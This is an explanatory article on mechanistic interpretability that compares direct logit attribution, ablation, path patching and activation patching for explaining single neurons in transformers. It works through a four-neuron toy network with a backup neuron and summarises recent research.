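# Dissecting, ablating and path patching single neurons: what each shows about a network's mechanism

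## What a neuron is and what it means to explain one

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A neuron, among the smallest of those parts, is a hidden unit that outputs a single number, its activation, for each piece of text the network processes. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Training set their weights, and nobody assigned any of them a job. To learn what one neuron does, researchers can dissect it, which means working out what sets its activation, what it adds to the rest of the network and what later parts do with that. They can also change its activation and measure how the network's output changes.

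### From a token to the logits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The example here follows the token "parents" in the prompt "The parents", where "are" would be a good next word and "is" a bad one.

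The model first looks up a vector for the token, its embedding. Older transformers added a second vector to mark the position, but most recent ones put position into the attention step instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The embedding is the first state of the residual stream, the running sum that the rest of the network builds up at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every component reads from and writes to. A component reads by multiplying the stream by some weights and writes by adding a vector to it.

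Each layer then makes two updates:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + (output of the MLP)

Attention heads move information between positions. At "parents", a head computes a weight for each position so far, multiplies a transformed copy of each position's stream by that weight, and adds the sum of the results to the stream at "parents". The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. A normalisation step comes before each update. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*).

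After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so experimenters often track a margin, which here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A margin of 2 makes "are" about 7.4 times as probable as "is". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this measure on sentences of this type in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

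The final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit splits into one term per component. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole sum, so the split is exact only if that number is held fixed. A component's term also leaves out its effect through later layers, which can be most of its influence.

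### The neuron and its two poles

In a plain MLP, a neuron's activation is

a = g(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the normalised residual stream, w_in is the neuron's input weight vector, b is a bias (many recent models have none) and g is a nonlinearity. The simplest common choice for g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron also has an output vector, w_out, and what it contributes to the residual stream is its activation times that vector:

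contribution = a × w_out

The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus an output bias if the model has one. Training fixes the direction in which each neuron writes, so only the amount it writes varies from text to text.

Any direction in the space of activations could carry meaning, but the nonlinearity g gives a reason to study individual neurons. If an MLP were purely linear, one could rotate its hidden layer, undo the rotation in the next set of weights and get a network that computes the same function with different "neurons". Because g acts on each neuron separately, the next weights can't undo the rotation, and Ferrando and colleagues note that this makes single neurons more likely to be independently meaningful. The hidden layer is therefore said to have a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, so its individual coordinates are a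 poor place to look for meaning. A privileged basis still falls well short of guaranteeing that each neuron has a meaning.

Many current models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron reads the stream twice:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

The first factor is the gate and the second is the up-projection. Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. This design, called SwiGLU, is common in model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma models use a close relative called GeGLU.

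The up-projection can be positive or negative, and nothing afterwards removes the sign. If the gate's input is 3, Swish gives about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 with an up-projection of 2 and about −5.7 with an up-projection of −2. The same neuron therefore adds its output vector to the stream on some texts and subtracts it on others. For example, a neuron's gate could open when a verb is due, with an up-projection that is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one, and an output vector that raises "are" and lowers "is". Both signs of its activation would be useful, because the neuron would promote "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones.

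*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts every gated neuron as two features, one per sign. When the gate input g is large and positive, Swish(g) is nearly g, so the activation is nearly the product of g and the up-projection u. That product equals ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]. For weight vectors of similar length, it is therefore most positive when the residual stream points along w_gate + w_up, and most negative when it points along w_gate − w_up. These two directions are nearly perpendicular and need not have related meanings. A researcher who collects only the texts with the highest activations will therefore miss the negative feature.

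*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes two complications. First, flipping the signs of both w_up and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which sign of the activation counts as "positive" is an arbitrary result of training. Second, Swish dips below zero, so a weakly negative gate input reverses the sign of the activation. For example, a gate input of −1 and an up-projection of −2 give +0.54. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons that do not fit the common simplification of Swish as a smooth ReLU, which ignores this negative region.

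### Five questions about one neuron

The practice of studying single neurons in this detail comes from work on image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that certain neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 detect curves, and gave seven arguments for it. Four concerned how the neurons respond to inputs. They responded to images optimised to excite them, to photographs containing curves and to drawn curves, and they stopped responding as the curve rotated. The other three concerned wiring. The incoming weights implemented a recognisable method of detecting curves, the downstream neurons included types that plausibly need curves, such as circle detectors, and setting the weights by hand according to the theory largely reproduced the behaviour.

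For a neuron in a language model, these arguments suggest four questions, and experiments on the output add a fifth:

1. What drives the neuron? Which tokens, and which earlier heads and neurons, push its activation up or down?
2. What function does it compute from them? It might need two conditions at once, or either of two, or it might grade one quantity.
3. What does it write? The output vector may favour some next tokens directly, or it may matter only to later layers.
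4. Which later components use what it writes?
5. How much does the model's output depend on it?

Direct dissection addresses the first four. Ablation replaces the activation with an uninformative value, and patching replaces it with the activation from another input. Both address the fifth when the experimenter measures their effect on the logits.

An answer to one question rarely settles another. Take the step from writing to use. The dot product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's input vector gives what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, a direct connection through the stream between parts that may be many layers apart. If it is zero, the later neuron does not pick up the earlier one directly. If it is large, the connection exists, but on a given text the later neuron may sit so far below its threshold that the extra push changes nothing. (A gated neuron has two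 input vectors, so there are two such numbers to check.)

The fifth question is the easiest to confuse with the others. Someone could answer the first four completely and correctly for the imaginary verb neuron, then remove it and see the margin between "are" and "is" barely change, because twenty other neurons do the same thing. The reverse also happens. A neuron that outputs the same large number on every text doesn't distinguish between texts, but removing it might wreck the model's predictions because later layers have adapted to that constant.

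### Correlation, intervention and mechanism

The easiest evidence to gather about a neuron is a list of inputs on which it is strongly active, but such a list can mislead. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues describe a curve neuron for which many of the most activating images are pictures of clocks. The list alone would support calling it a clock detector, but the neuron could instead be responding to the clocks' round edges. To test this, the researchers drew curves from scratch, without clocks, and the best drawings raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. They also distinguish three claims that a phrase like "curve neuron" can mean: that curves themselves cause the activation, that a wide variety of curves do so, and that nothing else does.

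Researchers can intervene on a network's input, for example by drawing a curve, or on the network itself, for example by ablating a neuron. Either intervention can separate a suspected cause from whatever normally accompanies it, which observation alone cannot do. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss a model that refuses harmful requests. Refusal may be decodable from activations at some layer only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both, in which case changing those activations would not change refusals. If changing them does change refusals, that cannot be the full explanation. Even then, in their view, the result shows only that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

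Joshi and colleagues are also wary of stronger claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt if something inside the network had been different. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For a single neuron this seems too pessimistic, at least in any one case, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the activation set to another value and read off the logits. But nobody can run every prompt with every value, so the difficulty is generalising from the runs researchers have done.

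That is why "mechanism" needs a demanding definition. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, follow the causality literature in defining a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect, and they warn that finding influential components is not enough to understand one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. They also want explanations to be falsifiable, which they define in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), as yielding testable predictions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a network's features on six levels. The fifth requires that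 intervening on a feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires an account that predicts counterfactuals, inside the network and in its behaviour, that were not used to build it.

An account of a neuron reaches the sixth level, and describes a "mechanism" in the sense used here, if it predicts the effects of new inputs and new interventions. For example, the activation of the imaginary verb neuron might follow the grammatical number of the subject or that of the nearest noun. These two accounts make the same prediction for "The parents", and testing more prompts like it won't distinguish them. The benchmark that Arora and colleagues use includes sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. The accounts predict opposite signs for these sentences, so at least one of them must be wrong. A good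 account should also predict roughly how far the margin will move if someone sets the activation to its value on "The parent".

### Why many researchers left single neurons

Explaining a neuron assumes that it has a coherent meaning, and many neurons do not appear to have one. Olah and colleagues reported that one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and that these share no subtle common feature. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The connections between them are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider individually.

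The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a meaningful property of the input, such as "is written in French". In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is 1%, that is one input in ten thousand. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. So a network with nonlinearities can store rare features together with few errors, and a researcher who inspects h will see it respond to two unrelated things.

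Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Two features can lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature and a rotation would separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the same caution and adds that methods for undoing superposition can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

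The best known of those methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained on a model's activations. The first layer maps the activations to a much larger set of features, and the second rebuilds the activations from those features. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and total feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sarcasm. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Transcoders instead learn sparse features that imitate what an MLP computes. For several years, work on mechanisms inside MLPs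 relied heavily on these learned features. Then in 2026, Arora and colleagues found circuits of raw neurons as small as circuits of learned features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. These findings have made the neuron a candidate unit of explanation again.

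## The measurements defined and computed on a four-neuron network

On a real model it is hard to tell when a measurement misleads, because nobody knows the mechanism in advance. In a network of four neurons, anyone can read the mechanism off the equations and check each measurement against it by hand. The network used here has two inputs, x and y, and outputs a single margin:

A = ReLU(x)

B = ReLU(x − A)

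C = 2

D = ReLU(y)

margin = 3A + 3B + C + 4D

In the data, x is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and y is always 0. When x is 1, A outputs 1. That cancels the x in B's input, so B stays at 0 and the margin is 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 5. When x is 0, only C is active and the margin is 2. So A signals x, and B is a backup that switches on only if A fails. C adds the same amount to every margin, and D responds to an input that never occurs. (In a transformer, A would have to be in an earlier layer than B, because neurons in the same MLP layer don't read each other's outputs.)

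Below, m(x) is the margin on input x, N(x) is the activation of neuron N on x, and m(x | N = v) is the margin on x after setting N to v and recomputing everything downstream.

### Contribution read from the weights

Direct logit attribution is the name for splitting the logits into one term per component. It needs no intervention. For a neuron and a margin, the formula is

contribution = activation × w_out · (u_correct − u_alternative) / s

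Here u_correct and u_alternative are the unembedding columns of the two tokens, with any learned scale folded in, and s is the number the final normalisation divides by. In the toy network, everything after the activation reduces to each neuron's coefficient in the margin, which is 3 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D. At x = 1, A contributes 3, C contributes 2, and B and D contribute 0, for a total margin of 5.

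The sum is exact, but removing A wouldn't necessarily lower the margin by 3, because later components may respond to what a neuron writes, and attribution leaves those responses out. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer transformer. An attention head in the first layer writes a vector, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together cancel about 91% of it. For a sentence about something in a cupboard, ending "either on the top or on the", attribution gives the first-layer head a substantial role in favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head's attributed contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text instead, so it can't have been using the cupboard sentence to pick the word.

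### Three ways to remove a neuron

The uninformative value that ablation puts in place of the activation is usually zero, the neuron's mean over the data, or its value on a random other input x′:

zero ablation = m(x | N = 0) − m(x)

mean ablation = m(x | N = average of N(x′)) − m(x)

resample ablation = average over x′ of m(x | N = N(x′)) − m(x)

Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the rest of the network once. Resampling runs the rest of the network for each replacement and then averages the margins. The two results can differ in a nonlinear network, although they agree in this one.

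When x = 1, setting A to zero makes B's input 1 − 0, so B outputs 1 and the margin stays at 0 + 3 + 2 = 5. Setting A to any value v between 0 and 1 gives the same margin, because 3v + 3(1 − v) + 2 = 5. Mean ablation sets A to 0.5 and resampling sets it to 0 or 1, so neither changes the margin on this input.

At x = 0, where A was already off, these two ablations still change the margin. Setting A to 0.5 raises it from 2 to 3.5, and resampling raises it by the same 1.5 on average. This is a side effect of the replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm a model. It can delete information the component carried, or it can "spoof" later components by inserting information that is wrong for this input. Setting A to 0.5 at x = 0 spoofs later components by sending them half the signal for x = 1.

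C is an even purer case of spoofing. Zeroing it lowers the margin by 2 on both inputs. But C outputs 2 on every input, so zeroing it deletes no information about x, and the whole effect comes from setting C to 0, a value it never outputs when the network runs normally. Mean ablation and resampling replace C's output with 2, so they leave the margin unchanged. C adds 2 to every margin and nothing to the difference between margins, so whether it is important depends on which of these a researcher wants to explain.

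Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with the constant that harms the model least on average. That constant is 2 for C and 0 for A. Setting A to 0 leaves the margin unchanged on both inputs, so A has no importance by this measure. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without the component, but it would be wrong to conclude that the intact network doesn't use A.

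Ablating B alone also changes nothing, since B was already at 0. Ablating A and B together lowers the margin at x = 1 from 5 to 2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of patching a set of components always equals the sum of their single effects plus the cross-interactions among them. For this pair the split is 3 = 0 + 0 + 3, so the whole effect is cross-interaction, and testing neurons one at a time can't reveal it. Testing every pair takes much more computation, because a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs.

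### Total, direct and indirect effects

To see why zeroing A does nothing, one can split its effect by route. Suppose an experimenter changes neuron N to the value v:

total effect = m(x | N = v) − m(x)

direct effect = m(x | N = v, later neurons kept at their original values) − m(x)

indirect effect = m(x | N unchanged, later neurons set to the values they take when N = v) − m(x)

These definitions follow *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which connects them to the measurements above. Ablation measures the total effect. Direct logit attribution, with the final normalisation held fixed, is the negative of the direct effect of zeroing the component.

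To measure the direct effect of A at x = 1, with v = 0, we hold B at 0 and remove A's 3 points, so the margin falls from 5 to 2. To measure the indirect effect, we hold A at 1 and switch B on, so the margin rises from 5 to 8. The total effect is −3 + 3 = 0. Attribution and ablation give different results for A because they measure different effects, and both results are correct.

This pattern is familiar in epidemiology. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) retells a standard example in which a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects were equal in size, a trial would find no difference in thrombosis between women who took the pill and women who didn't, even though the pill would still be affecting their blood.

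The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the margin is a plain sum of A's and B's contributions, but Pearl shows that in general they need not. If a further step capped the margin at 5, the direct effect would still be −3, but the indirect effect would be 0, because the cap turns 8 into 5. The total would still be 0, which is not −3 + 0. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change always equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. In the capped network, the reverse change starts with A at 0 and B at 1. Setting A back to 1 while B stays on leaves the margin at 5, so its direct effect is 0, and 0 − 0 gives the right total. So a statement like "60% of this neuron's effect is direct" may have no definite meaning in a real network, where the direct and indirect shares need not add up to 100%.

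### Path patching

Path patching measures such effects by intervening on connections. The experimenter sends a value from another run along chosen connections only and leaves the original value on the others. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, make this precise by copying parts of the network until every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For the toy network, with y at 0, that gives

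m(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3 ReLU(x₁) + 3 ReLU(x₃ − ReLU(x₂)) + 2

The copy x₁ feeds the route through A straight to the output, x₂ feeds the route through A and then B, and x₃ feeds the route through B alone. An ordinary run gives all three the same value. Starting from x = 1, an experimenter can replace any of them with 0:

| Copies changed from 1 to 0 | Routes patched | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
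| none | none | 5 | 0 |
| x₁ | A to output | 2 | −3 |
| x₂ | A through B | 8 | +3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | both routes out of A | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | both routes into B | 5 | 0 |

The last row shows that the importance of one path depends on which others the experimenter patches with it. The route from A through B has an effect of +3 when patched alone and no effect when the other route into B is patched too. If only A's signal to B changes, B receives x = 1 and a signal that A is off, a combination that never occurs in the data. If both change, B receives exactly what it would receive at x = 0 and stays off.

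Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the method to test hypotheses about which paths matter. They keep the original input on those paths, put a different input on all the rest and measure how much the output changes on average. The hypothesis that only the route from A to the output matters passes this test, because m(1, 0, 0) stays at 5 and m(0, 1, 1) stays at 2, as in the intact network. It correctly describes ordinary runs but wrongly predicts that zeroing A lowers the margin by 3. The hypothesis is therefore incomplete by the previous section's standard that an account of a mechanism must also predict new interventions.

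### Copying an activation in both directions

Activation patching takes the replacement value from one chosen contrasting input. Call x = 1 the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one. The experimenter can damage the clean run or restore the corrupted run:

damaging = m(clean | N = N(corrupted)) − m(clean)

restoring = m(corrupted | N = N(clean)) − m(corrupted)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call damaging an activation "noising" and restoring it "denoising". Noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. They warn that neither result implies the other.

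Patching neuron A has different effects in the two directions. Copying A = 0 into the clean run leaves the margin at 5, because x is still 1 and B replaces A's contribution. Copying A = 1 into the corrupted run raises the margin from 2 to 5, which closes the whole gap between the two inputs. In that run x is 0, so B is off whatever the value of A. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the clean run's margin of 5.

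Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the gap between the two directions. If one writes the damage as a positive drop in the margin, then

drop from damaging = gain from restoring + interaction

interaction = m(clean) − m(corrupted | N = N(clean)) − m(clean | N = N(corrupted)) + m(corrupted)

For A the interaction is 5 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −3, and the first equation becomes 0 = 3 − 3. A negative interaction means that the neuron's contribution shrinks when the rest of the network also has the clean input, as happens when the neuron has a backup. The interaction requires a nonlinearity. Without its ReLU, B would equal x − A and the margin would be 3A + 3(x − A) + 2 = 3x + 2, so changing A would have no effect in either direction.

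Large interactions also occur in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose the right name in a sentence about two people. One head scored +2.575 for restoring, the highest of all 144 heads, but only +0.294 for damaging, where it ranked twelfth, so its interaction was −2.281. How closely the restoring and damaging rankings agree depends on the prompts. When clean and corrupted sentences about subject–verb agreement differed in a single word, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996). On the name task, with all the names replaced, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

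The same quantity can have different names in different papers, depending on whether they treat the input or the neuron as the cause. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow mediation analysis, where the input is the cause and the neuron is a step on the way to the output. Their "indirect effect" is the effect of x that passes through A by any later route. McGrath and colleagues treat the neuron as the cause, so they would call the same quantity A's total effect (with the sign reversed).

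A component can be necessary but not sufficient, the reverse of A's situation, when a behaviour needs two things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, damaging the head breaks the completion, but restoring the head alone doesn't repair it, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does repair it. The neuron's clean activation already includes the effects of earlier components, so a successful restoration partly measures their contribution as well as the neuron's.

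Restoring also helps to interpret an ablation that has no effect. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple arrangements that produce a total effect of zero. One is self-repair, as with A and B. The other is erasure, in which a later component subtracts whatever the first one added. Replacing B with a neuron E = ReLU(A) that has a weight of −3 in the margin would produce erasure. Zeroing A at x = 1 has no effect under either arrangement, but copying A = 1 into the x = 0 run raises the margin by 3 in the network with B and leaves it unchanged in the network with E.

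### Backups, and neurons that never fire

Patching finds A but can't find B, because B is at 0 in both runs and copying its activation from one to the other changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates this to a puzzle about causation that philosophers call preemption. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken a moment later. Her rock is surely what broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. A is like Suzy and B is like Billy. Removing either neuron alone makes no difference, and B contributes only once A is removed.

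Philosophers distinguish preemption from overdetermination, where both rocks hit at once. Restoring would reveal two neurons that were both active and each sufficient. Mueller notes that when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated full overdetermination in a large language model. He also notes that causes in these models often add up, and when they do, each one remains visible.

The toy network illustrates a second problem that Mueller raises. The margin depends on B, and B depends on A, but at x = 1 the margin does not depend on A. Mueller's example, which he credits to Ned Hall, is a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. Surviving depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but nobody would say the hiker is alive because of the boulder. A circuit diagram can therefore have every link right and still mislead readers about how its first component affects its output.

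To find causes like B, Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as removing active ones. Setting B to 1 in the x = 0 run raises the margin from 2 to 5, so B can substitute for A. But setting D to 1 raises the margin by 4, more than any other neuron, and D also has the largest weight. Because y is always 0 in the data, D never fires and contributes nothing to any margin the network actually produces. Injection therefore shows what a neuron can do without showing whether the network uses that capacity.

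B and D switch on under different conditions. Zeroing A on an ordinary input switches B on, so B belongs in an account of how the network behaves under damage. Changing the other three neurons never switches D on, and only a new kind of input would. D therefore matters only for predicting the network's behaviour on such inputs.

The next table gives the result of each measurement on each neuron.

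| Neuron | Weight in margin | Direct contribution at x = 1 | Zeroing it at x = 1 | Mean, resample or damaging patch at x = 1 | Restoring patch at x = 0 | Setting it to 1 at x = 0 | What misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 | Ablation at x = 1 makes the neuron that signals x look idle |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | Attribution, single ablation and patching all miss the backup |
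| C | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Zeroing makes a constant look like a response to the input |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 | Its weight and the forced activation make an unused neuron look the strongest |

Mean ablation, resampling and damaging give an effect of zero for all four neurons at x = 1. A researcher who tested each neuron only on that input, with any of these popular methods, would conclude that no neuron contributes to the output.

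### Why patching and ablation can disagree

A theorem from 2026 explains one source of such disagreements. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a network that makes a yes-or-no decision by the sign of a score:

s(x) = r(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here αᵢ(x) is the activation of component i on input x, βᵢ is how far one unit of that activation moves the score, and r(x) is everything else. Take two inputs that the network handles correctly, a donor with a positive score and a receiver with a negative one. The theorem gives the effect of two interventions on the receiver's score:

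copying component i from the donor: βᵢ × (αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver))

ablating component i: −βᵢ × αᵢ(receiver)

Either intervention flips the decision only if it raises the score by more than the receiver's distance from zero. Whether patching does so therefore depends on the difference between the component's activations on two inputs, while ablation depends on its activation on one input. The size of one quantity does not limit the size of the other.

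The proof is short. The score is a sum, and by assumption the interventions leave every other term alone. So one replaces αᵢ(receiver) with αᵢ(donor), or with zero, and subtracts the original score. What remains is the change in a single term. To show that the two quantities can come apart, Khemais constructs an example. In its simplest version there are two components with β = 1 and r = 0, and each has an activation of −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor. The scores are −1 and 2. Copying either component adds 1.5 and takes the receiver to +0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating either one adds 0.5 and takes it to −0.5, which doesn't. Each component is sufficient under patching, and neither is necessary under ablation. (The negative activations are no obstacle, since gated neurons produce them routinely.)

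Khemais attributes this result to redundancy, but it also occurs without redundancy. If we drop one of the two components and set r to −0.5 on both inputs, the scores become −1 on the receiver and +0.5 on the donor. Copying the remaining component still flips the receiver's decision, and ablating it still doesn't. Redundancy does affect whether a component is necessary in the more usual sense, which is tested by removing the component from the run whose behaviour it supports. Ablating the lone component on the donor lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5 and flips the decision. With two components, ablating one lowers the donor's score from 2 to 1, which doesn't change the decision.

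In the four-neuron network, the theorem accounts for C. C's contrast between the two inputs is 0 and its level is 2, so patching it does nothing and zeroing it lowers the output by 2. The theorem does not account for A at x = 1. In Khemais's idealised model, the components write to the output independently and a linear function is applied to the result, so changing one component does not change another. Damaging and restoring a component must then have effects of equal size, because each swaps the same two values in the same sum. For A the effects are 0 and 3. Patching and ablation can therefore disagree either because patching measures a contrast and ablation a level, or because later neurons change in response to the intervention. A researcher cannot tell which reason applies from the disagreement alone.

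Neurons in a transformer's last MLP layer fit the idealised model well, because no later layer uses their output and only the final normalisation can make them interact. Neurons in earlier layers, however, are followed by whole layers of neurons that could act as B. Khemais tested the theory on small four-layer transformers, trained without a final normalisation on an artificial look-up task with two question formats. In one of these transformers, copying the output of the first layer's MLP from one format to the other flipped 85% of the answers. Editing the weights to remove the part of that output that differs between formats made 43% of the receiver format's answers wrong. Both methods showed that the MLP mattered, but they gave different estimates of how much.

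Khemais also removed 39 combinations of components from five of these networks and compared the results with the idealised model's predictions. The predictions tended to be worse when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a clean cutoff in interaction size below which the idealised model could be trusted, but the cutoff did not hold for the other 25.

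## What reading a neuron's weights and activations shows

Direct dissection scores its tests at the neuron or its immediate connections rather than at the model's output. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts from the whole range of the neuron's activation, and from both signs if it has two.
2. Guess what the active texts have in common, then construct new inputs on which the guess could fail.
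3. Trace the input weights back to the earlier components that drive the neuron.
4. Read the output vector to see which tokens it could promote or suppress.
5. Find the later components that pick up the output, and check that they do so on real text.

The last three steps start from weights, which are the same for every input. They can therefore reveal connections that the network didn't use on any of the collected texts, including many that it never uses on any text.

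### From curve circuits to universal neurons

The study of curve neurons in InceptionV1 is the model for this kind of work. Tests with drawn curves had already shown what those neurons respond to. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out how the network computes the response. More than 50,000 weights implement an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. A curve neuron has positive weights from earlier neurons that detect lines and simpler curves, at the places where those lines would lie along its preferred curve, and negative weights from earlier neurons with the opposite orientation. Curve neurons for other orientations use the same pattern, rotated. Researchers also set weights by hand according to this description, and the resulting neurons detected curves. This is a much stricter check than a list of images, because a wrong account of the algorithm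 would probably have produced neurons that don't detect curves.

A neuron's weights are easier to read in an image model than in a language model. The weights between two layers of an image model form small pictures, and a person can see a curve in them. A language-model neuron has hundreds or thousands of input weights, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, and the individual coordinates have no meaning on their own. To interpret the weights, a researcher has to multiply them by vectors whose meaning is already known, such as the output vectors of earlier neurons or the columns of the unembedding.

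*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons' weights and activations in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other copies that were active on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation, such as a particular word, a position or a grammatical role. The researchers also sorted neurons by their output vectors. Some neurons strongly promote a small set of tokens, while others, mostly in later layers, strongly suppress such a set. A further group, the entropy neurons, mainly changes how confident the prediction is. In GPT-2's plain MLPs, unlike gated ones, activations are almost never far below zero, so the output vector alone is enough to tell promotion from suppression.

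### Collecting inputs and testing the guess

A neuron in a small model trained on simple stories shows why step 1 covers the whole range. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) recorded the neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters the nonlinearity. The highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are". Someone who collected only the texts with the highest values would call it a speech-verb neuron and miss the pattern at the low end.

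The negative end may matter less than it seems to, though, because this neuron uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which turns both −7 and −4 into almost exactly zero. The neuron is off on "is", as it is on most tokens (its average pre-activation is −2.0). Texts with pre-activations near zero deserve more attention, because a small change there decides whether the neuron switches on. In a gated neuron, however, a large negative activation is passed on as output, so it needs its own explanation.

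For step 2, a language model can write the test inputs. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) had a model write 40 examples that matched a proposed description and 40 that did not, then checked whether the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the matching examples. This test is lenient because a description can pass while missing most of what activates the neuron.

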